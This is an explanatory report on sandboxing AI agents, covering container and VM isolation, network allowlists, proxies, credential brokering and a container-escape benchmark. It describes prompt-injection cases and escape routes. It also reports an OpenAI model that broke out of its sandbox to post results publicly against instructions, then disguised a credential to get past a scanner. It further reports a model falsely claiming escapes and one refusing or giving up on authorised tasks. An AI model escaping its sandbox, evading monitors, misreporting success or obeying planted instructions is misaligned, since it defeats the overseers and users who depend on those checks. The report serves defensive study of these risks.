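Inspect's default block on writable host folders in Docker sandboxes guards against both rewritten configuration files and misused symlinks, which are files that redirect to another location. According to AISI's manual, an agent with write access to a single folder could substitute a symlink for a folder that a later test will share, exposing host files that nobody meant to share. In both cases the damage appears in a different test from the one in which the agent caused it, which would make it hard to trace.

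A tester can still share a folder for reading only. Older software can protect the top folder but leave any other storage attached beneath it writable, so Inspect requires recent versions of Docker and the host's Linux kernel, and checks that the container software can make everything under the folder read-only. It also rejects the setup if the container has privileges that would let the agent make the folder writable again.

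If the agent must change files, AISI suggests copying them into the sandbox at the start. Another option is a Docker-managed volume, a storage area separate from the tester's own folders. Either way, the agent works on data that the host doesn't use for anything else.

Testers can turn the protection off with a setting whose name begins with "unsafe". The setting applies to every container in the configuration file, so a tester who needs one writable folder for one container removes the protection from all of them. It also turns off the version checks that protect read-only folders. Inspect requires the same setting for some less common kinds of volume, such as those that use external storage.

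These checks cover only shared folders. AISI warns that a privileged container, a host device or a Docker socket can still give an agent access to the host. Inspect may therefore accept a configuration with one of the worst errors if its shared folders comply. Someone has to read the rest of the configuration, which a team that copied its settings from an older project may not have done.

### A container inside a virtual machine

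An agent running in a container inside a VM has to defeat two barriers to reach the host. Using two barriers is valuable because they are different. Nested containers share a kernel, so a single kernel bug can defeat both. If the outer barrier is a VM, the same bug gives the agent control of the guest kernel but leaves the hypervisor intact.

Marchand and colleagues' escape tests use this structure. For each attempt, Inspect creates a VM, places a file with a secret text in it, starts Docker or Kubernetes inside the VM and then starts the container. The researchers put known flaws only in the container layer, not in the VM layer around it.

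Layers can also address different threats. Geiger (2026), in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, combines a Red Hat product, OpenShift sandboxed containers, with NVIDIA's OpenShell. The Red Hat product puts a VM boundary around each group of containers, and OpenShell applies rules to the files and network connections the agent uses inside the VM. Geiger argues that no single technology covers every threat. Red Hat sells one of these products, but the point holds for the designs above. A hypervisor protects the host's kernel but can't enforce rules about which files the agent reads within the VM.

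Nesting also means that an operator has to configure both the container and the VM. While developing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered four routes by which models reached the secret text without using the flaw that the task was about. In one, the model used an eBPF bug in a kernel that the researchers had prepared for a different flaw. Two others needed no bug. The models logged in to the VM over SSH, the standard service for remote login, because the VM still accepted the default credentials and the container had a network connection to it. The researchers disabled password logins, replaced the default keys and removed kernel features that the tasks did not need.

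## Restricting what the agent can reach over the network

An agent that a hypervisor keeps off the host can still send every file it can read to an outside server. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes an agent that reads a code repository in which an attacker has hidden instructions to upload private data. If the agent obeys, it sends the data over an ordinary network connection and doesn't need to break out of the microVM. Tuttle writes for Vercel, a cloud company with a commercial interest in the argument because it sells sandboxes with a built-in firewall (software that decides which network traffic may pass). But the example applies to any sandbox that allows unrestricted outbound connections.

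### Levels of network access

The strictest sandboxes have no network connection. This suits tasks whose materials fit inside the sandbox, such as repairing a program or analysing a file. Testers can also simulate outside services. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do office work, provides mock services such as email and scheduling. They run outside the sandbox, and the agent can reach them only through designated tools. Each service logs every request it receives, so graders can check whether the agent sent an email or only claimed to. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates similar tests automatically, runs them without internet access and makes its mock services return random errors on a quarter of calls to test how the agent handles them.

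A setting labelled "no network access" may still let some traffic through. Programs find a server by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as pypi.org into a numerical address. The security firm BeyondTrust found that a sandbox Amazon sells for running agents' code still allowed these lookups in its supposedly disconnected mode. A lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so an attacker who owns a name can receive data through the lookups and send instructions back in the replies. According to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026), Amazon said the sandbox was working as intended. It told customers who needed complete isolation to run the sandbox in a different mode, inside a private network they control, and to filter DNS lookups.

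An internal network connects sandboxes to each other but not to the outside. A hacking test with an attacking container and a "victim" container needs this kind of network. The agent can attack anything on it, so a tester should connect only what the agent is meant to reach. METR advises switching off the network for any container that holds a scorer or a hidden test set.

Programming tasks often need packages, which are pieces of software that other people have published. Most Python packages come from a public website called PyPI. An operator can run a package mirror, a local server that supplies copies of packages, instead of giving the agent access to PyPI. A mirror with a fixed set of packages needs no internet connection while the agent is working. Another kind, usually called a package proxy, fetches missing packages on demand and therefore has an internet connection. An agent that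 took over the proxy could use that connection.

An allowlist permits a few named destinations and blocks all others, including any the tester forgot to name. Under the "strict" level on Hawk, for example, a tester can name the two sites that Python packages come from. METR accepts only exact names at this level and opens only the two standard web ports, the numbered channels that websites use.

Open internet access is the loosest level. AISI chose it for the tests behind its July 2026 incident because it wanted the agents to work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. An operator can still protect internal systems. On Hawk, for example, permission to reach the whole internet doesn't let a sandbox contact other machines in the cluster.

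A sandbox's network access can change during a run. Vercel lets an operator allow full internet access while the sandbox installs software, restrict it before untrusted code runs, and reopen it later to send out results. This shortens the time in which data can leave, but it doesn't protect against a malicious package downloaded while access was open.

None of these settings covers the provider-run tools that bypass Inspect's sandbox, and METR tells testers to treat those tools as network access. METR's platform can be configured so that the server relaying requests to the model rejects requests for provider-run web search. The server also rejects requests that include an image by web address, since the provider's servers would fetch the image. The error message omits the setting that would lift the restriction, because the model under test may read it.

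### Inspect's Docker defaults

A tester who uses Docker with Inspect can describe the sandbox in a Compose file, which lists the containers to start and their settings. If the tester doesn't supply a Compose file, Inspect generates one that turns the network off while the container is running. Docker can still download packages when it builds the container's template, so an offline agent can have the software it needs.

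The protection disappears if the tester writes a Compose file, because AISI designed Inspect to replace the generated file with the custom one, not merge them. Docker's default then applies, which gives containers outbound internet access. A tester who only wanted to raise a memory limit or add a second container may therefore put the agent online without writing any network settings.

The two files below differ only in their last line:

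```
INTERNET ACCESS ON                 NETWORK OFF

services:                          services:
  default:                           default:
    image: python:3.12-bookworm        image: python:3.12-bookworm
    init: true                         init: true
    command: tail -f /dev/null         command: tail -f /dev/null
    # no network setting               network_mode: none
```

Each file starts one container with Python installed. The "init" line only helps the container shut down properly, and the "command" line only keeps it running. To keep several containers offline, a file needs the "network_mode: none" line under each one. If the containers have to communicate, the tester can put them on an internal network instead.

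Hawk treats the same files differently. METR starts every sandbox without internet access, and at the "standard" level a task's Compose file can enable it. The file on the left therefore gives an agent internet access on a tester's laptop but not on Hawk. If a team develops a test on Hawk and then shares it with people who run it on Docker, an agent that had always been offline could gain internet access.

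Hawk's default is safer, but it can spoil results. If an evaluator using the "strict" level forgets to list a site that the task needs, the agent's connections fail and Hawk reports no error. An evaluator who doesn't look into the failures might conclude that the model couldn't do the task. METR recommends doing a small trial run first and checking what the sandbox can reach.

### One package download through a proxy

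A proxy makes network connections on behalf of other programs, so an operator can use it to enforce an allowlist. Suppose an agent installs a Python package with pip, Python's standard installer. Pip gets the list of available files from pypi.org and then downloads one from files.pythonhosted.org, so the operator has put both names on the allowlist.

Before pip can download from pypi.org, something has to look up the site's IP address. In some designs, pip passes the name to the proxy, which does the lookup. In others, the sandbox does the lookup itself, and the operator has to filter lookups as well as connections. Otherwise the agent can use lookups to send data out, as BeyondTrust found in Amazon's sandbox. Vercel's firewall applies the same allowlist to lookups and connections. On the more restricted networks for Hawk's Kata VMs, a lookup returns only a placeholder address, and a proxy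 outside the VM makes the real connection.

The proxy then compares the name with its list. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, documents a proxy that lets a request to pypi.org through and rejects a request to example.com with an error that the host is not on the allowlist. An entry that covers every name under a shared ending such as ".co.uk" would include sites that anyone can register, and Hawk rejects such entries for its restricted Kata networks. An empty list is also risky because its meaning varies between products. Blaxel's *Proxy domains* describes a sandbox in which an empty allowlist permits every destination that the operator has not explicitly forbidden.

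This check is useful only if the agent's traffic goes through the proxy. By default, Blaxel's filter depends on programs obeying a setting that tells them to use the proxy. Pip obeys it, but an agent can write a program that ignores it. Blaxel also offers a firewall rule that forces all traffic through the proxy. Docker's sandboxes do something similar by blocking connections that don't use web protocols. METR goes further on its most restricted Kata network, where the VM has no network card and the agent has no other route to the internet.

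Next, pip opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind "https" web addresses. PyPI's server presents a certificate, a signed file that proves its identity, and pip checks it. The firewall around Vercel Sandbox reads the site's name from the unencrypted start of this exchange, checks it against the allowlist, and usually forwards the rest without decrypting it. Magpie's proxy doesn't decrypt the connection either. Both can therefore control which site the agent contacts, but not which page it requests or what it sends. If an operator allows a code-hosting site so an agent can read documentation, the agent may also be able to upload files there.

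A proxy has to decrypt requests to control them individually. The operator makes the sandbox trust certificates that the proxy issues, and the proxy then reads each request before encrypting it again for the real server. Vercel does this for domains that the operator selects, so a rule can permit one kind of request to one part of a site. However, an attacker who took over the proxy could also read the decrypted contents, including any passwords.

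Finally, the proxy writes a log entry. If it hasn't decrypted the connection, it can record when the sandbox contacted files.pythonhosted.org and how much data passed, but not which package pip downloaded. Software called glovebox, which METR uses to harden its Kata VMs, records every byte that crosses a VM's boundary and shuts the VM down once the recording passes about 8 GiB. That limits how much an agent could steal in one run, but testers have to put large datasets in the sandbox beforehand. A log can help investigators after an incident, but it can't stop one unless a person or a program acts on it in time.

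Pip can now install the package, but the checks only covered where the file came from, not whether it was safe. Anyone can publish on PyPI, and some packages run their own code during installation. Tuttle suggests sending package downloads through a proxy that scans them.

### Why permitted services matter

Operators drawing up an allowlist tend to ask what data could leave through each destination. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that they should also ask what each destination can reach. It cites the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents could contact only a package proxy on their allowlist, but the proxy was connected to the internet and the agents got out by exploiting flaws in it. A sandbox's security therefore depends on that of every permitted service, including services that other people wrote and maintain.

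A permitted service may also hold credentials. A package proxy must authenticate its callers, and it may have some accounts that can change the packages it stores and others that can only read them. An agent that gained write access could replace a package that other sandboxes, or the company's own developers, would later install.

Inspect gives each test item a fresh sandbox, but if the allowlist includes a shared storage service, data that one agent saves there can be read by other agents after the first sandbox is gone. One agent could leave the answer to a challenge on the service and another could find it, which would ruin the test even if neither intended to cheat. An operator can prevent this by giving each sandbox its own storage area, or by allowing agents to read from the service but not write to it.

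METR forbids testers on Hawk from putting Datadog or Sentry on an allowlist. Hawk sends its own records to these two monitoring companies, and an agent that could contact them might be able to mix false records with the real ones.

### The certificate flaw in Vercel Sandbox

A permitted server can leak data even if nobody has taken it over. On 12 October 2026, the security start-up AIR described such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that AIR's researchers designed a certificate that the sandbox could send to a server on the allowlist. The certificate could make that server send a request containing information from the sandbox to another server, which an attacker controlled. The firewall would not block this because the sandbox itself contacted only an approved server.

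AIR told Vercel about the flaw. Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, said Vercel replied that it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix it. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes only from AIR, the company that found the flaw. Hoffman said AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

Hoffman also said the flaw appeared to have existed for a long time, so it was probably present in August 2026, when Vercel invited hackers to attack its sandbox for rewards totalling up to $1 million. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the challenge included defeating the firewall and reaching unauthorised destinations. The challenge was due to close by 1 September at the latest (Vercel, 2026), about six weeks before AIR published its findings, which suggests that even a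 well-funded search can leave a flaw unreported.

The weakness is hard to remove because part of it lies in how the approved server handles certificates, and that server might be outside the control of both the sandbox's operator and Vercel. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the allowlist short, since every additional server is another possible relay, and by keeping valuable secrets out of the sandbox.

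### Credential brokering

Agents often need a secret key to use an outside service. The agent can read any key stored inside the sandbox, and a stolen key may keep working long after the operator has deleted the sandbox.

Credential brokering avoids this by keeping the key in a proxy outside the sandbox. Suppose an agent has to submit results to an online database. It sends the request without a key. The proxy decrypts the request, checks that its destination is the database, adds the key, encrypts the request again and sends it on. Vercel's firewall does this, and it can restrict the key to a single operation, such as submitting results, even if the key also allows reading other people's records. E2B, another sandbox company, lets operators write a reference to a stored secret in a rule, and its proxy substitutes the secret in outgoing requests.

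Hawk also keeps the model provider's key out of the evaluation program by using an intermediate server like the one AISI describes for Inspect. The program identifies itself to that server with a short-lived token.

Brokering prevents an agent from copying a key out of the sandbox, but the agent can still use the service while the sandbox is running. If the proxy adds a key to every request to an email provider, an agent that follows a malicious instruction can send emails from the owner's account. The operator has to restrict which requests receive the key and give the key no more permissions than the task needs.

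The proxy also has to send the key to the right place. Docker Sandboxes, the product in the University of Cambridge's trial, keeps keys in a proxy on the host. In 2026 a researcher at the security company Endor Labs found that this proxy did not properly enforce the destinations a developer had approved. The flaw involved agent kits, ready-made agent configurations that can come from third parties. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* explains that once a developer had approved a malicious kit, it could have the developer's real key sent to an attacker. The microVM around the agent still worked correctly. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, the flaw affected keys for 13 services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026. The researcher demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and the findings don't confirm any widespread theft.

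### The OpenClaw experiment

In April 2026 AISI published *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, which describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. AISI's engineers put the agent in a sandbox on their research platform and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. At first they blocked every outside connection except those to internal proxies, through which the agent could reach language models.

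OpenClaw identified AISI from domain names in its network settings and in certificates. It worked out an AISI employee's full name from a username in its DNS settings. Hardware identifiers and version numbers revealed which cloud company AISI used and what kind of machine the sandbox ran on. The agent worked out from its own configuration files how AISI routed and authenticated its requests to language models. It also asked one of the model services for a list of available models and received the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had adapted for research. The names described the projects, so the agent could reconstruct a timeline of AISI's work.

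The agent used files and services its operators had left within reach, without escaping the sandbox. Most of these contained nothing that people would normally treat as secret. Most programs would do no harm with a username in a network setting, but an agent can combine it with other clues.

AISI's engineers tried to close the gaps after each round. *How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping* (Pignati, 2026), a summary on a security vendor's blog, describes three fixes. The engineers began with credential brokering. They put a proxy next to the agent to add the real keys to its requests, and they replaced the revealing DNS entries with generic ones. OpenClaw bypassed the proxy by connecting directly to the services behind it, and it read their certificates, which still contained AISI's name. AISI confirms this bypass in its own account.

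The engineers then added network rules that forced all of the agent's traffic through the proxy. The proxy still passed on any request to a permitted model service, so the agent could use it to get the list of research models. The engineers then restricted the proxy to requests that generate text and blocked those that return information about the service. Pignati reports no bypass of this last fix, but this is weak evidence that the fix would hold against a more capable agent or a longer attempt.

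The first two fixes failed because of gaps that also exist in commercial products. An agent can ignore a proxy that the network does not force it to use, and a list of permitted hosts does not control what the agent requests from them. The experiment is weaker evidence of what agents do unprompted, because AISI had told OpenClaw to investigate. It also involved only one agent on one platform.

The details OpenClaw learned would matter more in a test with outside connections. Many of AISI's evaluations require agents to use websites and services that AISI does not control. An agent could include an employee's name or details of the infrastructure in its requests, either because a malicious web page contained instructions to do so or because of its own reasoning. OpenClaw also concluded that it was in an evaluation, which can make test results less reliable if an agent changes its behaviour.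 Removing more identifying details may not stop an agent from reaching that conclusion, since an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test, as AISI points out.

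## Sandboxes around coding agents and other deployed agents

A deployed agent needs the user's own files and accounts, so its sandbox has to give it access to some of what the sandbox is meant to protect. A coding agent often needs a password or key to run the program it is repairing, and an agent that answers email has to read messages from strangers.

Developers of these products can also make the agent ask its user before taking a risky action, though how well this works depends on the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company designed its coding agent, Claude Code, for developers who can read a shell command and judge whether it is dangerous. Anthropic designed Claude Cowork for general office work and did not expect its users to judge such commands, so it put the agent's work inside a VM with fixed limits.

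### What the products allow by default

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a sandbox mode that limits what its commands can do and a separate approval policy that determines when it must ask the user. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes. In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run routine commands within the workspace, the project folder it is working in. Full access removes the limits on files and the network.

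When Codex starts, it recommends workspace-write mode for folders under version control (software that records changes so that developers can undo them) and read-only mode for other folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Even in workspace-write mode, some files in the workspace stay read-only, including the version-control records and Codex's own settings, which an agent might otherwise loosen. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI permits only these two modes and requires approval for unfamiliar internet domains.

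Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Without it, Claude Code can read files but asks for approval before editing them or running most commands. Users who turn the sandbox on can either let commands run inside it without approval or keep the approval requests.

The settings below date from June 2026 for Codex and October 2026 for Claude Code.

| Product and setting | File access | Network access | What triggers a request for approval |
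|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, read-only | Reads files | Off | Editing a file, running a command or using the network |
| Codex, workspace-write | Reads files; writes in the workspace and temporary folders | Off | Editing outside the workspace or running a command that needs the network |
| Codex, full access | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits | Nothing |
| Claude Code, sandbox off | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits | Editing a file, running most commands or using the network |
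| Claude Code, sandbox on, commands allowed automatically | Commands read almost the whole computer; they write in the project folder and a temporary folder | No site allowed at the start | Contacting a new site or retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox |

Both companies let commands read more files than they can change. Programs need files from all over the computer, but this access leaves secrets exposed. By default, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read stored passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no list of files to block, so users have to name them. Codex users can also make chosen files unreadable.

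Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages and can't reach the user's computer. It can use the internet while it installs the software a task needs. OpenAI removes the secrets used during setup before the agent starts work, and the agent then works without internet access unless the user has enabled it.

Docker Sandboxes and NVIDIA's OpenShell can enclose agents made by other companies. The agent keeps its own approval settings, but the developer can relax them because the sandbox adds a second boundary. Docker's boundary is a microVM. OpenShell's operator writes the rules for files and network connections rather than choosing from a fixed set of levels like Codex's.

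Claude Cowork gives the agent access only to the folders that the user shares. The user can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files there but not delete them. Passwords stay on the host, outside the VM. Companies run security software on employees' computers to detect attacks, and Anthropic had not anticipated that the isolation would prevent this software from seeing inside the VM. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

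### Actions outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks a password file only in the sandbox settings, a shell command can't read it but the file-reading tool still can. Hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments) and local MCP servers (add-ons that connect the agent to other tools and data) also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Anthropic advises users who want all of this behind one boundary to run the whole Claude Code process in a container or another enclosure.

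Commands can also run outside the sandbox. Some programs don't work inside it, so Claude Code may retry a failed command outside it, usually after asking the user. A user who has told Claude Code to always allow a certain command has also approved retrying it outside the sandbox, perhaps without realising it. If missing software prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without one by default. Administrators can turn off the retry and make Claude Code refuse to start without a sandbox. A company that relies on the sandbox for security should do both.

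Even a complete sandbox has to be in place before the agent handles anything untrusted. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review, and its settings file contained a hook. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer.

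Rashidi reports that hackers demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Cursor at the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026. Entrants had to cross a security boundary while the agent was doing an ordinary task, such as opening a file or web page that the attacker controlled. The rules excluded attacks that only persuaded a model to say something or that needed an unsafe mode.

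### Approval requests and approval fatigue

Claude Code originally relied on approval requests alone. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, an effect called approval fatigue. A developer who has approved thirty harmless test runs in an afternoon is likely to approve a request to delete a folder without reading it.

The 93% approval rate doesn't measure how often users were careless, because most of an agent's requests are probably harmless and a user who read every one might approve nearly as many. A better measure would be how often users approve requests they should refuse, which would require mixing dangerous requests in with ordinary ones.

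A sandbox reduces permission prompts because the user approves a boundary once and the agent can then act freely inside it. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal usage. Anthropic does not report how many people or sessions it counted, over what period, or whether it compared similar work with and without the sandbox. Its staff may also use the product differently from its customers.

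A large drop is plausible, since the sandbox lets most commands run without approval. But the 84% figure can't establish Anthropic's claim that the sandbox reduces requests "safely", because it measures interruptions, not harm. Whether safety improves depends on how users handle the remaining requests. If they read those more carefully, approvals become more useful as well as rarer, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence of this.

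Experienced users of Claude Code let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to watch for the agent going off course instead of checking each step. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

Both companies also let a second model review requests in place of the user. Claude Code's "auto mode" blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it misses about 17% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends using it in addition to a sandbox, not instead of one. The reviewer in Codex reviews only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as a blocked network request. It refuses the most dangerous ones outright, and if the review itself breaks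 down, Codex does not carry out the action. A reviewing model doesn't get tired as a user does, but like any filter that reads a command's text, it may misjudge what the command will do.

### A malicious instruction and a secret key

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The project folder contains a secret key to the company's database. An attacker has added a paragraph to the project's setup notes telling AI agents to send the key to a website as part of a routine check. A well-trained model will usually ignore the paragraph. In a benchmark of such attacks by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt and try 100 times. In this example, the model follows the attacker's instructions.

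**With approvals only**, the agent reads the notes and the key, which needs no approval, and then asks to run a command that sends the key out. The key stays safe if the developer notices the unfamiliar web address and refuses, but a tired developer who approves the command gives the attacker the key. The attacker can make approval more likely by putting the command inside a script with an ordinary name, so that the request shows only the script's name.

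**File limits only.** The sandbox stops the agent from changing anything outside the project folder, so it can't damage the rest of the computer. But the key is inside the folder, where the agent has to work. The command stays within the file limits, so it runs without a request for approval and sends the key over the open network. File limits alone can therefore be worse than approvals with a careful user, who could have refused the command. The developer could make the key unreadable, but then any test that needs the database would fail.

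**File and network limits.** The agent reads the key and runs the command, but the sandbox blocks the connection because the attacker's site isn't on the allowlist. If the product asks about new sites, the developer sees a request for an unfamiliar address and could still approve it. A strict allowlist, which Claude Code offers as a setting, removes that risk by refusing without asking. The attacker doesn't get the key, though the developer will probably have to find out why the agent attempted the connection.

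Network limits without file limits would not be enough either, because the agent could alter a startup script that would later send the key from outside the sandbox. Even with both limits, the agent could copy the key into the source code, and the developer might publish it without noticing. Claude Code can reduce this risk through credential brokering, which gives commands a placeholder instead of the real key.

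In February 2026, during an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code. They looked like ordinary setup steps, but one was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the instructions. Anthropic then repeated them 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Training a model to distrust text it finds in files doesn't help much against this attack, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack. The default file limits in Claude Code's sandbox would not have been enough, since they let commands read credentials.

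The other case involved Claude Cowork, which had both kinds of limit. Outside researchers showed that instructions in a malicious file in the shared folder could make Claude upload the user's other files to Anthropic's servers using the attacker's key. Those servers were on the allowlist because Cowork needs them to work, so the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now has a proxy in the VM that rejects any request to its servers that lacks the session's own token. According to Anthropic, the established parts of its sandboxes, such as the hypervisor, have been dependable, and the part that failed here was a proxy it had written itself.

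### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In both of those cases an attacker supplied the instruction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that broke its limits without an attacker. OpenAI had trained it to work alone for very long periods and was letting a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. When the model met a barrier in its sandbox, it often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

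In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a method that improved the result significantly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an office chat service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then posted the result publicly.

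This was an escape as well as an out-of-scope action, because the model crossed a barrier that OpenAI had set up to stop it. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The disclosure did little obvious harm, but if the submission had contained a trade secret, OpenAI couldn't have taken that back either.

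In another task, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so to get around the scanner. OpenAI concludes that a safeguard that checks one action at a time can allow every step of a plan that nobody would approve as a whole. Approval requests have the same weakness, since each shows the user a single command.

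OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it. It turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better, after finding that models forgot them during long sessions. It added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user, and it gave users a better view of what the model had done. None of these changes altered the sandbox itself, though OpenAI describes its rebuilt system as having several layers of defence.

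OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited internal access. It had observed no serious circumvention since then when it published its account several weeks later.

The evidence for restoring access is fairly thin. OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model might not repeat the same action in a replay. The actions it rated as minor include a failed attempt to log in to other employees' machines and a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop. That command did no damage only because it timed out. The monitor also brings back part of the approval problem, because a user has to decide whether to continue each paused session. OpenAI has been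 adjusting the monitor to interrupt less often.

### What researchers have not measured

Rashidi's survey of 39 papers found no study that shows which protections stop the most attacks. Five of the papers propose ways to isolate agents, and six propose access controls, which restrict the particular actions an agent may take. None compares a method from one group with a method from the other on the same attacks. It is therefore unknown whether a team with limited time should build a stronger sandbox or write narrower permissions, or how much it would gain from doing both.

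Researchers also tend to test defences against attacks they designed themselves. One study that Rashidi reviews instead collected 1,709 denylists (lists of forbidden commands) from projects on GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. None of the papers proposing isolation or access controls tested its own method against those bypasses. These figures don't apply directly to the sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code, which don't depend on the text of a command, but they are a strong reason not to rely on a denylist alone.

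Another gap is that people make mistakes when they write the rules. Every access control system in the survey depends on its rules being correct and addresses only whether the software enforces them. A hurried developer may allow an entire website because one page was blocked, or approve a command permanently to avoid being asked again. Rashidi suspects that such mistakes cause at least as much risk as failed enforcement, but nobody has measured them.

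The survey's figure for out-of-scope actions, up to 17.1%, comes from a study of about 7,500 runs with four agent products. Claude Code had the highest rate. Its rate was 0.0% when the user's request stated what the agent was authorised to do, and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. Stating the limits of a task is therefore an easy precaution, but the result also suggests that the agent relied on that statement instead of working out the limits from the task itself. The study didn't test whether any access control system would have blocked the extra actions.

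Rashidi works alone and did not search the literature exhaustively, so he may have missed studies that fill some of these gaps. He also reports other researchers' results without repeating their experiments. Eight of his 17 categories contain a single paper, and he can't tell whether those subjects are new or his search missed other papers on them.

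## Testing whether models can break out

OpenAI's long-horizon model took about an hour to find a vulnerability in its sandbox, but operators can't learn from a single incident how often models succeed or which weaknesses they can use. Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench to measure this for containers. In each of its 18 tasks, a model must escape a container that the researchers deliberately weakened.

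### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Four tasks involve orchestration software, six involve the host's kernel, and eight involve the runtime, the software that starts containers and sets their privileges. The runtime tasks include the common misconfigurations, such as an exposed Docker socket. The researchers planted only weaknesses that were already public, and wrote a working solution for each task to confirm that a model could solve it.

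To prove an escape, the model has to submit the exact secret text from a file in the surrounding VM. It is given the file's location. This strict test is useful because some models claim to have escaped when they haven't. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, falsely claimed success in 70% of the failed runs that the researchers examined.

The model has a shell, a network connection and, in most tasks, root privileges inside the container, but no search tool. Its instructions state that it works for an ethical security company, should escape the container and may do anything necessary. They don't mention the weakness. Nobody monitors the run, so the model doesn't need to be stealthy.

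A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need. Level 1 tasks take less than ten minutes, and level 5 tasks take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two levels.

In the first round, nine models attempted each task five times. Each attempt was limited to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. One successful run by Claude Opus 4.5 took 47 tool calls. The model checked for an exposed Docker socket, found none, and then tried and failed to open the host's disk directly. It then listed the container's capabilities and noticed one that ordinary containers don't have. Its first program to exploit this capability failed, but a corrected version read the secret text.

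### First results

GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2 and in 40% of runs at level 3. Marchand and colleagues reported that no model escaped at levels 4 and 5. Smaller models escaped much less often overall, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of runs and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in 16%.

The results on the easy tasks matter most in practice. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that misconfigurations like the ones in these tasks can easily arise in developers' tools and hastily built tests. An operator who makes one of these errors should assume that a strong model could get out if it tried.

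GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Refusals may also have lowered its score. More than 40% of its runs contained language resembling a refusal, often a demand for proof of authorisation, and some of its output described tasks as impossible. In 92% of its failures, it stopped trying before its tokens ran out. The 27% therefore partly reflects its tendency to stop early. The Claude models almost never gave up early, so their scores are a better guide to their ability.

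### Tokens, cost and hints

Average success across all tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase in tokens added a similar number of percentage points. On a single task, however, a model may fail at every small budget and then succeed once it has enough tokens to complete a long plan. In one runtime task, the successful runs all used similar numbers of tokens, which suggests that one long attempt works better than several short ones. In a task with an exposed list of host programs, successful runs varied widely in length, so many short attempts might work better.

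Many runs cost about $1 at the time. Someone who wanted an agent to escape could therefore afford repeated attempts, and a malfunctioning agent that nobody was watching could make dozens before anyone noticed the bill.

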